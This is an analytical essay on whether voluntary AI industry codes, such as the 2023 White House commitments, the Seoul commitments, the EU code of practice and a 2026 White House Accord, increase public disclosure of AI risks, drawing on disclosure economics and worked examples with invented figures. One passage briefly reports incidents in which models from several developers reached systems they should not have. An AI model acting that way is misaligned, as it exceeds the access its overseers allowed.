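# Do Voluntary Industry Codes Increase Corporate Disclosure of AI Risks?

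## Voluntary disclosure codes and how their effect is measured

A voluntary disclosure code is a published set of promises to make information public. Companies may join or leave it, and no law requires them to keep the promises. Since 2023, governments and industry bodies have relied on such codes to get developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to disclose what their models can do and what harm they might cause. Developers usually test a new model before release to see how well it performs and whether it could cause harm, for instance by helping someone attack a computer network. Outsiders can repeat few of those tests, so they learn about a model mostly from two kinds of document. A system card, which some developers call a model card, comes out with a model and describes its capabilities, tests, risks and limits. A safety framework is the developer's published policy on which dangerous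 capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The question is whether signing a code makes a company publish more in these documents than it otherwise would.

### From a company's own pledge to a code that law backs

The Canadian government leaflet *Voluntary Codes* (Industry Canada, 1998) defines voluntary codes as "non-legislatively required commitments" that companies, associations and other organisations make to influence or control behaviour. The definition covers very different arrangements. *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* (Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, 2007) sorts them by who sets the terms: firms or their associations, a public agency that invites anyone to join, or government and industry in negotiation.

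The loosest voluntary code is a pledge that a company makes by itself. McDonald's made one when it replaced its Styrofoam boxes with paper, and the AI developer Anthropic made one with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework. A trade association's code also involves competitors, who have a stake in each other's behaviour. The best known is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's association launched in 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster. AI's nearest equivalent to such an association is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Promises to a government are tighter still, such as those the White House obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023 and from nine more over the following year. The tightest codes are backed by law. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act relies on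 codes of practice to turn its general requirements into concrete obligations. The Act still binds a developer that declines to sign a code. A disclosure duty, which is a legal obligation to publish specified information, falls outside this range because companies do not choose whether to sign up to it.

How strongly a code binds its signatories (the companies that have publicly accepted it) also depends on who checks their compliance and what happens to those that fail. Some codes let companies assess themselves, while others require a check by a third party. Sanctions for breaking a code range from peer pressure to public naming, expulsion and fines. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes how the association of America's chemical distributors began with self-assessments in 1992 and voted in 1998 to send outside auditors to members' sites. It expelled nine companies that refused the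 audits but would not name them. No American trade association at the time required its members to publish the results of such checks, so a code could be strict about conduct without producing any public information.

The AI codes have weaker enforcement than the distributors' code had. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes AI self-regulation as relying on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examined the White House commitments and the similar promises that developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The only accountability mechanism it found was companies' own reports, which nobody outside the companies verifies.

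### What counts as more disclosure

A code might change whether a company publishes a document, what the document covers, whether it is accurate, or whether it comes out in time to matter. A code can improve one of these without improving the others, and studies that report "more disclosure" have often measured only whether a document was published.

Counting documents is misleading when their contents are thin. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Over 90% described the model's architecture and performance scores, but more than 80% contained nothing on interpretability, or how far anyone can explain the model's outputs. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a card's safety section may contain little more than a warning that the model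 "may generate harmful content", with no test method or observed failures. A researcher who checked only whether the section existed would record that card as disclosing risks.

Accuracy is much harder to measure because it takes a second source to compare with the company's figure. Studies of pollution give some reason to doubt what companies report. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) cite research by Kim and Lyon that found a strategic bias in the greenhouse gas reductions companies voluntarily reported to the US government. For AI, outsiders mostly lack the means to check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scorecard, used public information to answer 100 yes-or-no questions about each of 13 developers. Twelve published tests of their models' capabilities, and two released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat those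 tests. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, although a model may do well on a question simply because it was in that data.

A safety report published months after a model's release cannot help anyone decide whether to adopt the model at release. Only four of the 13 developers tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

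What a study has measured depends partly on who received the information. Here, disclosure means information that a company makes public, not confidential briefings to a government or a competitor. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that only the sixth of the eight White House commitments promises public reporting. Another promises to share information with governments and other companies. Wang and colleagues found evidence that nine of the 16 signatories shared safety information with other companies and that two, OpenAI and Anthropic, shared it with the US government. A company could keep that promise without telling the public anything, so a company that scores badly on public evidence may still have kept its word in private, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

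The other distinction is between capability information, which concerns what a model can do, and risk information, which concerns possible harms, safety tests, incidents and safeguards. Companies have a commercial reason to publish capability information, whereas risk information can bring lawsuits. All 16 White House signatories reported their models' capabilities, but the White House commitments are an unlikely cause. On the 2025 index, developers earned 40% of the available points for capabilities and 32% for risks, a gap that Wan and colleagues attribute to these incentives. The gap is modest and based on only a handful of questions. Still, an index that combines the two kinds of information could rise because of better marketing, without anyone learning more about the risks.

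### Why high scores among signatories prove little

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI 83% for its public evidence of keeping the White House commitments, and the 16 signatories averaged 53%. To measure whether the commitments increased disclosure, one would have to compare these scores with what the same companies would have disclosed without them. The commitments had no effect on OpenAI's score if it would have reached 83% anyway, but they did have an effect on Apple, which had the lowest score at 13%, if it would otherwise have published nothing. Companies might disclose even without a code, because customers and investors ask questions. Some economic theory also predicts unravelling, in which people read silence as bad news until every company but the worst discloses.

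Researchers cannot observe what signatories would have disclosed without the code, so the obvious comparison is with companies that did not sign. But the two groups may have differed before the code existed. If such a difference led some companies to join, it is a selection effect. According to Morgenstern and colleagues, researchers commonly suspect that participants are bigger, faster growing or better managed. The White House scores may also reflect selection. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Having two more months to publish hardly explains the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already suited the commitments.

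The same problem affects a comparison that looks more favourable to codes. On the 2025 index, signatories of the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than other developers. Companies that submitted their own reports to the index were given May and June 2025 to write them, and the final code came out only in July. Much of the difference therefore probably predates the signatures, although companies could still correct their entries in August and September, and some may have prepared for the code while it was in draft. Selection can also lower the signatories' average, if companies with poor records join a code to deflect criticism.

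### A worked comparison

Suppose that a code asks AI developers to publish their safety tests. The figures below are invented.

| Share of companies publishing safety tests | Before the code | After the code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| Non-signatories | 30% | 45% | +15 points |
| Gap between them | 30 points | 35 points | +5 points |

Someone who looks only at the "after" column finds signatories 35 points ahead and may credit the code with all of it. Thirty of those points were there before the code existed. Someone who follows only the signatories sees a rise of 20 points, yet companies that never signed rose by 15 over the same period, perhaps because customers had begun to ask for safety tests. The signatories' rise beyond that of the others is

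(80 − 60) − (45 − 30) = 5 points.

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It estimates what the signatories' figure would have been without the code by adding the non-signatories' 15-point increase to the signatories' starting 60%. It then compares the result, 75%, with the actual 80%.

The 5 points measure the code's effect only if disclosure would have changed by the same amount in both groups without it. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) calls this the parallel trends assumption. Signatories can start far ahead, as they do here, because the subtraction removes any fixed difference in level. But the assumption fails if they would have improved faster than non-signatories even without the code.

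If the signatories had been hiring safety staff for years and would have risen from 60% to 80% without the code, its true effect is zero, but the calculation still yields 5. The usual precaution is to check whether the groups were already diverging in earlier years. Roth and colleagues warn that this check often lacks the statistical power to detect a real divergence. For AI, there may be no earlier years to check, because the transparency index first appeared in October 2023, three months after the first White House signatures.

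The assumption also fails if non-signatories copy signatories. Suppose non-signatories would have reached only 35% without the code, and gained their other ten points by imitating signatories. If signatories would have followed the same trend without the code, they would have reached 65%. The code therefore raised disclosure by 15 points among signatories and ten among non-signatories, but the calculation again gives 5. Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020), who studied such spillovers in environmental programmes, separate the effect of joining a programme from the effect of the programme's existence. A government deciding whether to sponsor a code should care about the second effect, and comparing members with non-members can badly understate it. A similar error occurs if companies start publishing while they are still negotiating the code, because their "before" figure then includes part of its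 effect.

The result also depends on whether "alike" means a rise of the same number of percentage points or the same proportion. The non-signatories' rise of 15 points was also a rise of one half. If the signatories' share had risen by one half, it would have reached 90%, and an outcome of 80% would make the code look harmful. The groups in AI are also tiny. Five points among 16 signatories is less than one company, while the standard statistical methods assume many companies in both groups.

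Evaluations of real programmes give the same range of answers. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency launched the 33/50 programme, which invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% and then by 50% from 1988 levels. By 1995 releases had fallen by 55%, and many people, including the agency, called the programme a success. Harrison argues in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* that this figure overstates the programme's effect. More than a quarter of the fall came before the programme began. Between 1990 and 1995 participants cut their releases by 55% and non-participants by 36%. Because participants accounted for only part of total releases, the extra 19 points amount to 11% of all releases in 1990. Harrison thinks the true effect is even smaller, because the companies that signed may have been the ones already inclined to cut.

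All of these calculations compare a code with no code. Harrison adds a more demanding baseline, the policy a government might have adopted instead. A code can produce more disclosure than doing nothing and still produce far less than a law would, which matters if the code is the reason no law passed.

This section also considers other industries because the AI codes date only from 2023 and no study has randomly assigned companies to sign them or not. Writing in 2025, Wang and colleagues saw little evidence yet on how voluntary AI policies compare with mandatory ones. Chemical and power companies have worked under voluntary programmes since around 1990, and US law makes many factories report their toxic releases whether or not they join one, so researchers can track both members and non-members. Coglianese and Nash review that literature in *Motivating without Mandates* and conclude that the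 effects, where studies find any, are generally small, and that the most effective programmes depend on community pressure and the threat of regulation. Most of this research measures emissions, though, and publishing a safety test differs from cutting pollution in that it costs less and can give a plaintiff evidence.

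## What AI developers have promised to publish

Since July 2023, seven codes have set out what AI developers should do about risk. Most of their clauses concern conduct, such as testing a model before release, protecting it from theft or setting up a safety team. The clauses about publishing are short, and the newest code, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, seems to have none.

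The White House commitments came first. In September 2023, Canada's government published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, meant to apply until Parliament passed an AI law, but the bill lapsed in January 2025. A month after Canada published its code, the G7 governments adopted the Hiroshima Process code of conduct. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, accepted safety commitments from their national industry alliance. The European Commission received the final code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025.

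Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each signed the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the Accord. When one of them publishes a system card, it may be keeping several promises at once, so readers cannot tell from the document alone which code prompted it, if any did.

| Code | Who signed | What they must publish | By when | Exceptions | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
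| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | Reports on capabilities, limits, safety tests and societal risks | No date; one report for each significant release | Less powerful models; test results too dangerous to publish | Nobody named | No penalty |
| Canadian code, 2023 | Mostly Canadian companies, including Cohere and BlackBerry | Capabilities, limits, types of training data, steps taken against risks | No date | Systems not open to the public | Nobody named | No penalty |
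| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Nobody at adoption; open to any developer | Reports on tests, limits and risks; risk management policies | Each significant release, then kept up to date | None spelled out for the reports | Nobody; the OECD collects companies' answers | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | A safety framework, and how the company applies it | Framework by February 2025 | Added risk; sensitive commercial information | Nobody named | No penalty |
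| Chinese commitments, 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | Capabilities, limits and safety practices | No date | None spelled out | No published procedure | No penalty |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | About two dozen companies by August 2025; xAI accepted only the safety chapter | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, for the most powerful models | No date for the public summaries | Unnecessary summaries; security; commercial secrets; models similar to safe ones | The EU's AI Office | Fines for breaking the AI Act |
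| White House Accord, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | No audit results, by published accounts; a roadmap for safety controls | Roadmap by 31 December 2026 | None reported | An auditor the company hires, and its board | No penalty announced |

### Which models the promises cover

A critic who accuses a company of withholding a report on a model must first show that the company had promised one. In the July 2023 White House text, the promises about particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models at that frontier. The version that eight more companies signed in September instead compares a new model with the signatory's own most advanced one.

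Both versions let the company make the comparison. Suppose a developer releases a cheap model that scores slightly below its flagship on most tests but gives better help with chemistry. The model is probably not more powerful overall, so the developer doesn't have to publish a report on it, even though outsiders might badly want to know about its chemistry abilities. The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, nearly every large model released in 2026 is beyond the frontier and needs a report. If it refers to the time of each release, a July signatory that trails its competitors may never have to publish one.

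The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and it requires the developer to notify the Commission when a model crosses that threshold. The threshold is crude, since better methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing. But an official can check it against the company's records, which isn't possible with a standard like "overall more powerful".

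Most of the publishing promises do not cover models that a company uses only internally. The 2023 White House reports are due for public releases, the Hiroshima reports for "significant releases", and the Canadian publishing measures apply to systems that the public can use. Under these promises, a developer could therefore use its strongest model internally for months, to write code or do research, without having to publish a report on it.

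### What the reports must contain

The sixth White House commitment set the pattern for much of what followed. In it, companies promise to publish reports on a model's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. The reports should include the company's safety evaluations, the results of adversarial testing (in which testers try to make the model misbehave) and a discussion of societal risks such as bias. The Hiroshima code has nearly the same list and adds risks to human rights. However, its list begins with "for example", so a company could leave out an item and still argue that it had published a transparency report with "meaningful information".

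Canada's code has one item that the White House list lacks, a description of the types of training data. The Chinese commitments cover capabilities, limits and safety practices in a few lines.

The Seoul commitments are mostly about procedure. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explains what the company would do if it reached them. Signatories also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their frameworks. A framework describes what the company plans to do about a dangerous model, but may include little about any particular model. Frameworks and system cards complement each other, because a worrying test result in a system card means more if the company said beforehand what result would worry it.

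Some of these promises are easy to check, and others are nearly impossible to break. The Seoul signatories had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, so anyone could check online whether they had met the deadline. A promised "discussion" of societal risks could be one paragraph long. Another Seoul clause commits companies to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their risks, which a company can do by stating that none do. The EU code encourages signatories to consider whether they could make their technical documentation public, so a company can follow it by considering publication and deciding against it.

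The codes also differ in who receives the information. Signatories of the EU code's safety chapter send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. They also report serious incidents to the Office, the most serious within days. The public gets summaries of the frameworks and model reports, with "high-level descriptions" of the results. Under Canada's code, developers keep a database of incidents but do not promise to publish it, and the Hiroshima code deals with incidents mainly through sharing between organisations. Counting only public documents would therefore leave out most of what companies write under the EU code.

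The commitments also set few deadlines. The White House text requires a report for each significant release but doesn't specify when, so a company that publishes four months after release has not clearly broken its commitment. The EU code normally requires companies to send the full model report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, but it sets no such deadline for the public summary.

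### What companies may leave out

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. If testers find a way to get instructions for a biological weapon out of a model, publishing their full method would help others do the same. Companies also have some claim to keep techniques they paid to develop from competitors.

The White House commitments deal with the first problem by including tests of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The Seoul exception is wider, because a signatory may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The signatory itself weighs that benefit against its own interest in secrecy.

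Such exceptions leave outsiders unable to tell whether a company omitted information for safety or to avoid embarrassment, and often whether there was anything to omit. If a system card has no section on biological risks, the company may have withheld the results responsibly, or it may never have run the tests. The White House text does not require the company to note that the section is missing.

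As written, the EU code has the broadest exceptions. Signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove whatever would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. They can skip the summary for a model that is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe. But these exceptions are easier to police than Seoul's, because the AI Office holds the fuller report and can compare it with the published summary. Under the Seoul text, companies should share what they cannot publish with trusted bodies such as their home governments, but only "as appropriate".

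### Who checks, and what a breach costs

Of these texts, only the EU code gives an outside body the job of deciding whether signatories have kept their promises to publish. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a questionnaire on the Hiroshima code in which companies describe their own practices. Canada's code calls for third-party audits before release, but these cover the AI system rather than the developer's disclosures, and the code includes no promise to publish them.

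Voluntary codes carry no penalties, but the US Federal Trade Commission might be able to act when a company breaks its promises. The commission polices deceptive business practices, and a company that advertises a safety promise while ignoring it might be deceiving its customers. The commission would still have to show what the promise required, which is harder when the wording is vague.

The EU code is the only one tied to a law that carries fines. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with that law, the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

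The fine is for breaking the Act, though, and the Act requires much less publishing than the code does. It mainly requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Its safety provisions concern assessing risks, reducing them and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A signatory that sent the AI Office an excellent model report but never published a summary of it would have broken the code, but it is far from clear that it would have broken the law. The threat of a fine therefore gives companies a much stronger reason to report to the regulator than to inform the public.

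### The White House Accord of 2026

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Trump uses "super intelligence" as his preferred term for AI in general, so the Accord covers current AI as well as future systems (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Five of the six companies had also signed the 2023 commitments. The sixth, xAI, appears as SpaceX in the later White House statements. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but are not among the six.

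*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. First, a company should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. Third, an external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls independently. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

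The Accord goes further than the 2023 commitments in covering models still in training, including systems the public has never used. Under the Accord, an outsider also assesses the company's controls, whereas in 2023 companies promised outside testing of the models themselves.

But the auditor reports to the board committee, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish the findings. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also mentions no such duty and describes the committee as reviewing internal progress reports. On these accounts, a company could give its directors a damning audit report and tell the public nothing without breaking the Accord.

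The Accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on 3 December 2026, when they met the administration's AI task force, which had adopted its charter in October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). Each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

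The roadmap is the only item on this timetable that companies have to make public. It will describe how a company intends to build its controls, which is useful to know but less informative than a test result. Outsiders can check the other milestones only if someone chooses to disclose them. If a company says it has hired an external auditor but doesn't give the auditor's name and terms of engagement, outsiders learn only that a contract exists. The promise about board review is weaker still. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, so a company could miss that date and still say it had kept its promise.

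The term "auditor" is also vague. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could agree a narrow scope with a firm that had helped design the controls under review, and the firm's favourable report would count as much as a thorough one. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the gap is real. Desai also wants assessors' reports to state their scope and limits so that regulators and customers can judge what the assessor examined, though this would help customers only if they could see the reports.

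Duball found that the administration had announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and left out the Federal Trade Commission when he listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors. According to the Accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads this as keeping a tougher federal regime possible, though the reference is vague and Trump has opposed new AI safety rules.

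The Accord could still increase disclosure indirectly. Directors who have read a critical audit may find it harder to approve a reassuring system card, and a company pleased with its audit may publish it. Both effects are guesses for now. Mascellino reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had already disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems they should not have. Those disclosures came before the Accord, so any measurement of its effects should not count them.

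The 2023 promises to publish formally remain in place alongside the Accord. The companies said in 2023 that they intended to keep their commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and the accounts of the Accord do not describe it as a replacement. For most of the six, then, the public reporting promise is still the 2023 one, whose scope is uncertain.

### From codes to companies' own frameworks

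A general promise has no effect until a company turns it into a procedure. For the most serious risks, that procedure is usually the safety framework. Some frameworks are older than the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Before hosting an AI summit in November 2023, Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, released with the request, listed practices they might adopt. At Seoul, companies committed to publishing by a set date.

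The Seoul commitment lets each company decide nearly everything in its safety framework. The company picks the risks it tracks, sets the threshold at which a risk becomes intolerable and chooses the tests that show whether a model has crossed it. A critic who says a developer broke its Seoul promise will therefore usually end up arguing about whether it broke the version of its own framework that applied at the time.

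Developers also revise their policies. Under the Seoul text, signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that they explain the changes publicly. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy, dropping an earlier pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The same revision introduced regular public reports on risk.

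Anthropic's revision promised less about the company's conduct and more about its disclosure, so whether it counts as progress or retreat depends on the measure. A researcher who counts published documents would record an improvement, but one who cares whether a company will stop when it said it would might record a retreat.

Developers' freedom to rewrite their frameworks also makes compliance harder to compare over time. A developer that lowers its threshold for action in 2024 and raises it in 2026 can comply fully in both years while behaving quite differently. Readers need at least the old versions and a list of the changes. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework and to justify material changes to it within 30 days, so their frameworks are no longer purely voluntary.

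### Is loose wording a fault?

There are reasonable arguments for vague codes. Nobody knew in 2023 which tests would best reveal a dangerous capability, and if a code had prescribed that year's tests, companies would have ended up reporting scores on benchmarks that were too easy for later models. The UK government admitted that some practices on its list might prove "technically infeasible or undesirable" and called the document "not the final word". Vague terms also make companies more willing to sign. A code that required full publication of safety tests might have attracted two companies instead of 16, leaving the other 14 with no commitments at all. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both described the Accord as a start.

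A promise puts little pressure on a company if nobody can show it was broken, because customers, journalists and investors can punish only the breaches they recognise. A company that publishes a thorough report and one that publishes two paragraphs can both claim to have kept the same commitment, which reduces the reward for being thorough. The hope that disclosure practice will develop also depends on someone tightening the text later. The 2023 White House commitments have not been revised in over three years, and the next code the White House obtained was about audits.

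Uncertainty about the science is a reason for a code not to fix which tests a company runs or what score should cause alarm, but it doesn't justify leaving open whether the company publishes the results by the day of release, says which results it has withheld, or names its auditor. Those points can be settled without knowing how to test a model. The Seoul commitments did this for one document. They set a fixed date for companies to publish a framework but left its contents almost entirely to them.

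## What economic theory predicts about voluntary disclosure

A well-known argument in economics implies that companies will disclose what they know even without a code, but it rests on several assumptions, most of which fit AI badly. If the argument held for AI, a code could change little, because developers would already be publishing whatever their customers wanted to know. A code can help where it makes one of the failed assumptions hold.

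### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. A buyer can see that a box holds at most 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and cannot lie about it, but may say as little as he likes. If the label reads "at least six", the box must hold exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label is empty. Buyers who think this way assume the lowest number that the seller's statement allows, so the seller does best by stating the true number.

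The proof works by contradiction. Suppose two sellers with products of different quality made the same statement. Buyers would offer both a price between what the two products are worth. The seller of the better product would then prove its quality to get a higher price. Sellers of different quality therefore cannot make the same statement or both stay silent. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the customer again, and who therefore has the most to gain from hiding something. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misstate them, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

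The argument also works with less suspicious buyers. Suppose that five AI firms have models with risk levels from 1 (the safest) to 5, and that only the firm itself knows its level. The public judges a firm that discloses by its true risk and assumes that a silent firm has the average risk of all the silent firms. If disclosing costs a firm *c*, in the same units as risk, a firm with risk *r* discloses when

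*r* + *c* < the average risk of the silent firms.

The table takes the firms in order, starting with the safest, and assumes that every safer firm has already disclosed.

| Firm deciding | Risk the public assumes if it stays silent | Its burden if disclosure is free | Its burden if disclosure costs 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 5.2 |
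| 5 | 5 | 5 | 6.2 |

When disclosure is free, firms 1 to 4 each do better by disclosing. Firm 5 gains nothing by disclosing, but the public can infer its risk because it is the only firm that stays silent. Unravelling is then complete, and the public learns every firm's risk.

If disclosure costs 1.2, firms 1 and 2 still disclose. Firm 3 would bear 4.2 by disclosing and only 4 by staying silent, so it stays silent and disclosure stops there. The public then treats firms 3, 4 and 5 alike, which makes firm 3 look worse than it is and firm 5 look better.

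Grossman concluded that a law requiring disclosure adds nothing when disclosure costs nothing. The same would be true of a voluntary code. But he told readers to treat his conclusion "with extreme caution", because it fails once disclosure is costly.

### Can the public trust what a company publishes?

Grossman considers only statements that anyone can easily check afterwards, such as the weight of a diamond. A patient learns nothing from a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody can verify it. Much of a typical system card is more like the doctor's claim than the diamond's weight. Even a precise test score is hard to check if the company keeps the test questions private.

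Developers probably rarely invent results, because employees could expose them and a false claim could lead to a fraud case. They are more likely to choose which results to show. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* acknowledges that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively. It also discusses "safetywashing", in which an organisation looks safe by publishing figures that have little to do with actual safety.

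In one of Milgrom's models, a buyer has time to absorb only a few facts about a product, so the seller reports the most favourable ones. A buyer who knows how many facts there were can correct for this by assuming that each missing one is no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a developer runs 40 safety tests and publishes the best ten. Readers who know about the other 30 will discount the report heavily, but readers who think there were only ten will take it at face value. Outsiders rarely know how many tests were run. Milgrom's prediction of full disclosure holds only if the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

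Grossman suggests that a seller whose claims are too costly to check can offer a warranty instead, because buyers can easily see whether a car, for example, has broken down. Warranties help less with AI because the victim of a cyberattack carried out with a model is often not the developer's customer, and it may be impossible to prove that the attack would have failed without the model.

### Does the public know that the company has something to report?

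Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back even information that rivals couldn't use against the firm. He argued that outsiders can't be sure the manager has any information, so they can't tell a firm with bad news from one with no news.

To see the effect, make disclosure free again and add five firms that have never tested their models and whose average risk is 3. The public cannot tell which firms have run tests. Firms 1, 2 and 3 disclose as before. That leaves firms 4 and 5 among the five untested ones, and the average risk of the silent is

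(5 × 3 + 4 + 5) / 7 ≈ 3.43.

Firm 4 would look worse if it disclosed its true risk of 4, so it stays silent. It would have disclosed if the public had known it had results. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found that firms disclose more readily as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information.

Whether an AI company can plausibly claim that it has no findings to disclose depends on the risk. Few people would believe that a leading developer had released its best model without testing whether it could help hackers, so silence about hacking looks suspicious. Silence about whether the model makes lonely users dependent on it is easier to explain, because the company may never have tested for that.

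A firm can also skip a test so that it has nothing to report. Whether this helps the firm depends on what it would have to do with a bad result. In the example, an untested firm that stays silent counts as a 3.43. If it ran the test and published only a result of 3 or better, it would count as a 2.57 on average. Testing is therefore worth up to 0.86 to a firm that is free to withhold bad results.

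If every firm has to publish whatever it finds, firms with bad results can no longer hide among the untested, so people assume an untested firm is average, a 3. A firm that tests can also expect a 3 on average, so even a small testing cost is enough to deter it from testing. A code that asked companies to publish all their results without requiring them to test could therefore leave everyone knowing less. Lawsuits have a similar effect if a plaintiff can demand the company's internal results.

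This calculation omits other reasons to test, such as fixing problems in the model before customers find them. Those reasons are strong for a major developer, so test avoidance is more plausible for obscure risks than for well-known ones.

### Is disclosure cheap, and does it help rivals?

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that if disclosure has a cost, for instance because competitors can use the information, a firm discloses only news good enough to outweigh that cost. In the five-firm example, the cost was 1.2 regardless of the news. For AI developers, the cost is probably higher for bad news, which makes it harder to get the riskiest developers to disclose.

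Part of the cost of disclosure is legal. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, warns that without liability protection, developers may have strong reasons to suppress a risk they have found but not yet fixed. Participants also worried that detailed risk scenarios would help people misuse models, and favoured sharing the details only with trusted technical bodies.

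The other part comes from competitors. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic warned people to patch their systems, and in doing so also showed rivals how far it had got. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing".

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a danger and can publish a warning that helps defenders. A rival sees the warning, infers that the laboratory may be ahead, and decides whether to speed up its own research. In the model, advanced laboratories lose more when the rival speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often.

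Suppose, using invented figures in Ding's formulas, that advanced laboratories make 60% of all dangerous findings, and that the rival gains from speeding up only if at least half of the warnings come from advanced laboratories. If the rival always sped up, so many advanced laboratories would keep quiet that the rival would no longer gain from it. If it never sped up, most warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would gain from speeding up. The rival therefore speeds up some of the time.

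Suppose the benefit of warning is 2 and the cost of preparing a warning is anywhere between 0 and 10. If a rival speeds up in response, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and any other laboratory loses 1. The rival then speeds up after half of all warnings. Among laboratories with a dangerous finding, 10% of the advanced ones and 15% of the others publish it.

If a code or a subsidy raises the benefit of warning to 3, those shares rise to 15% and 22.5%, and the rival now speeds up after 75% of warnings. Half the warnings still come from advanced laboratories, so someone who studied only the published warnings would see more disclosure and no sign that the race had intensified.

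Ding also finds that having a confidential channel alongside public warnings can sharply reduce how often those public warnings make rivals speed up. A code that added such a channel could therefore make warnings safer but move some of them out of public view.

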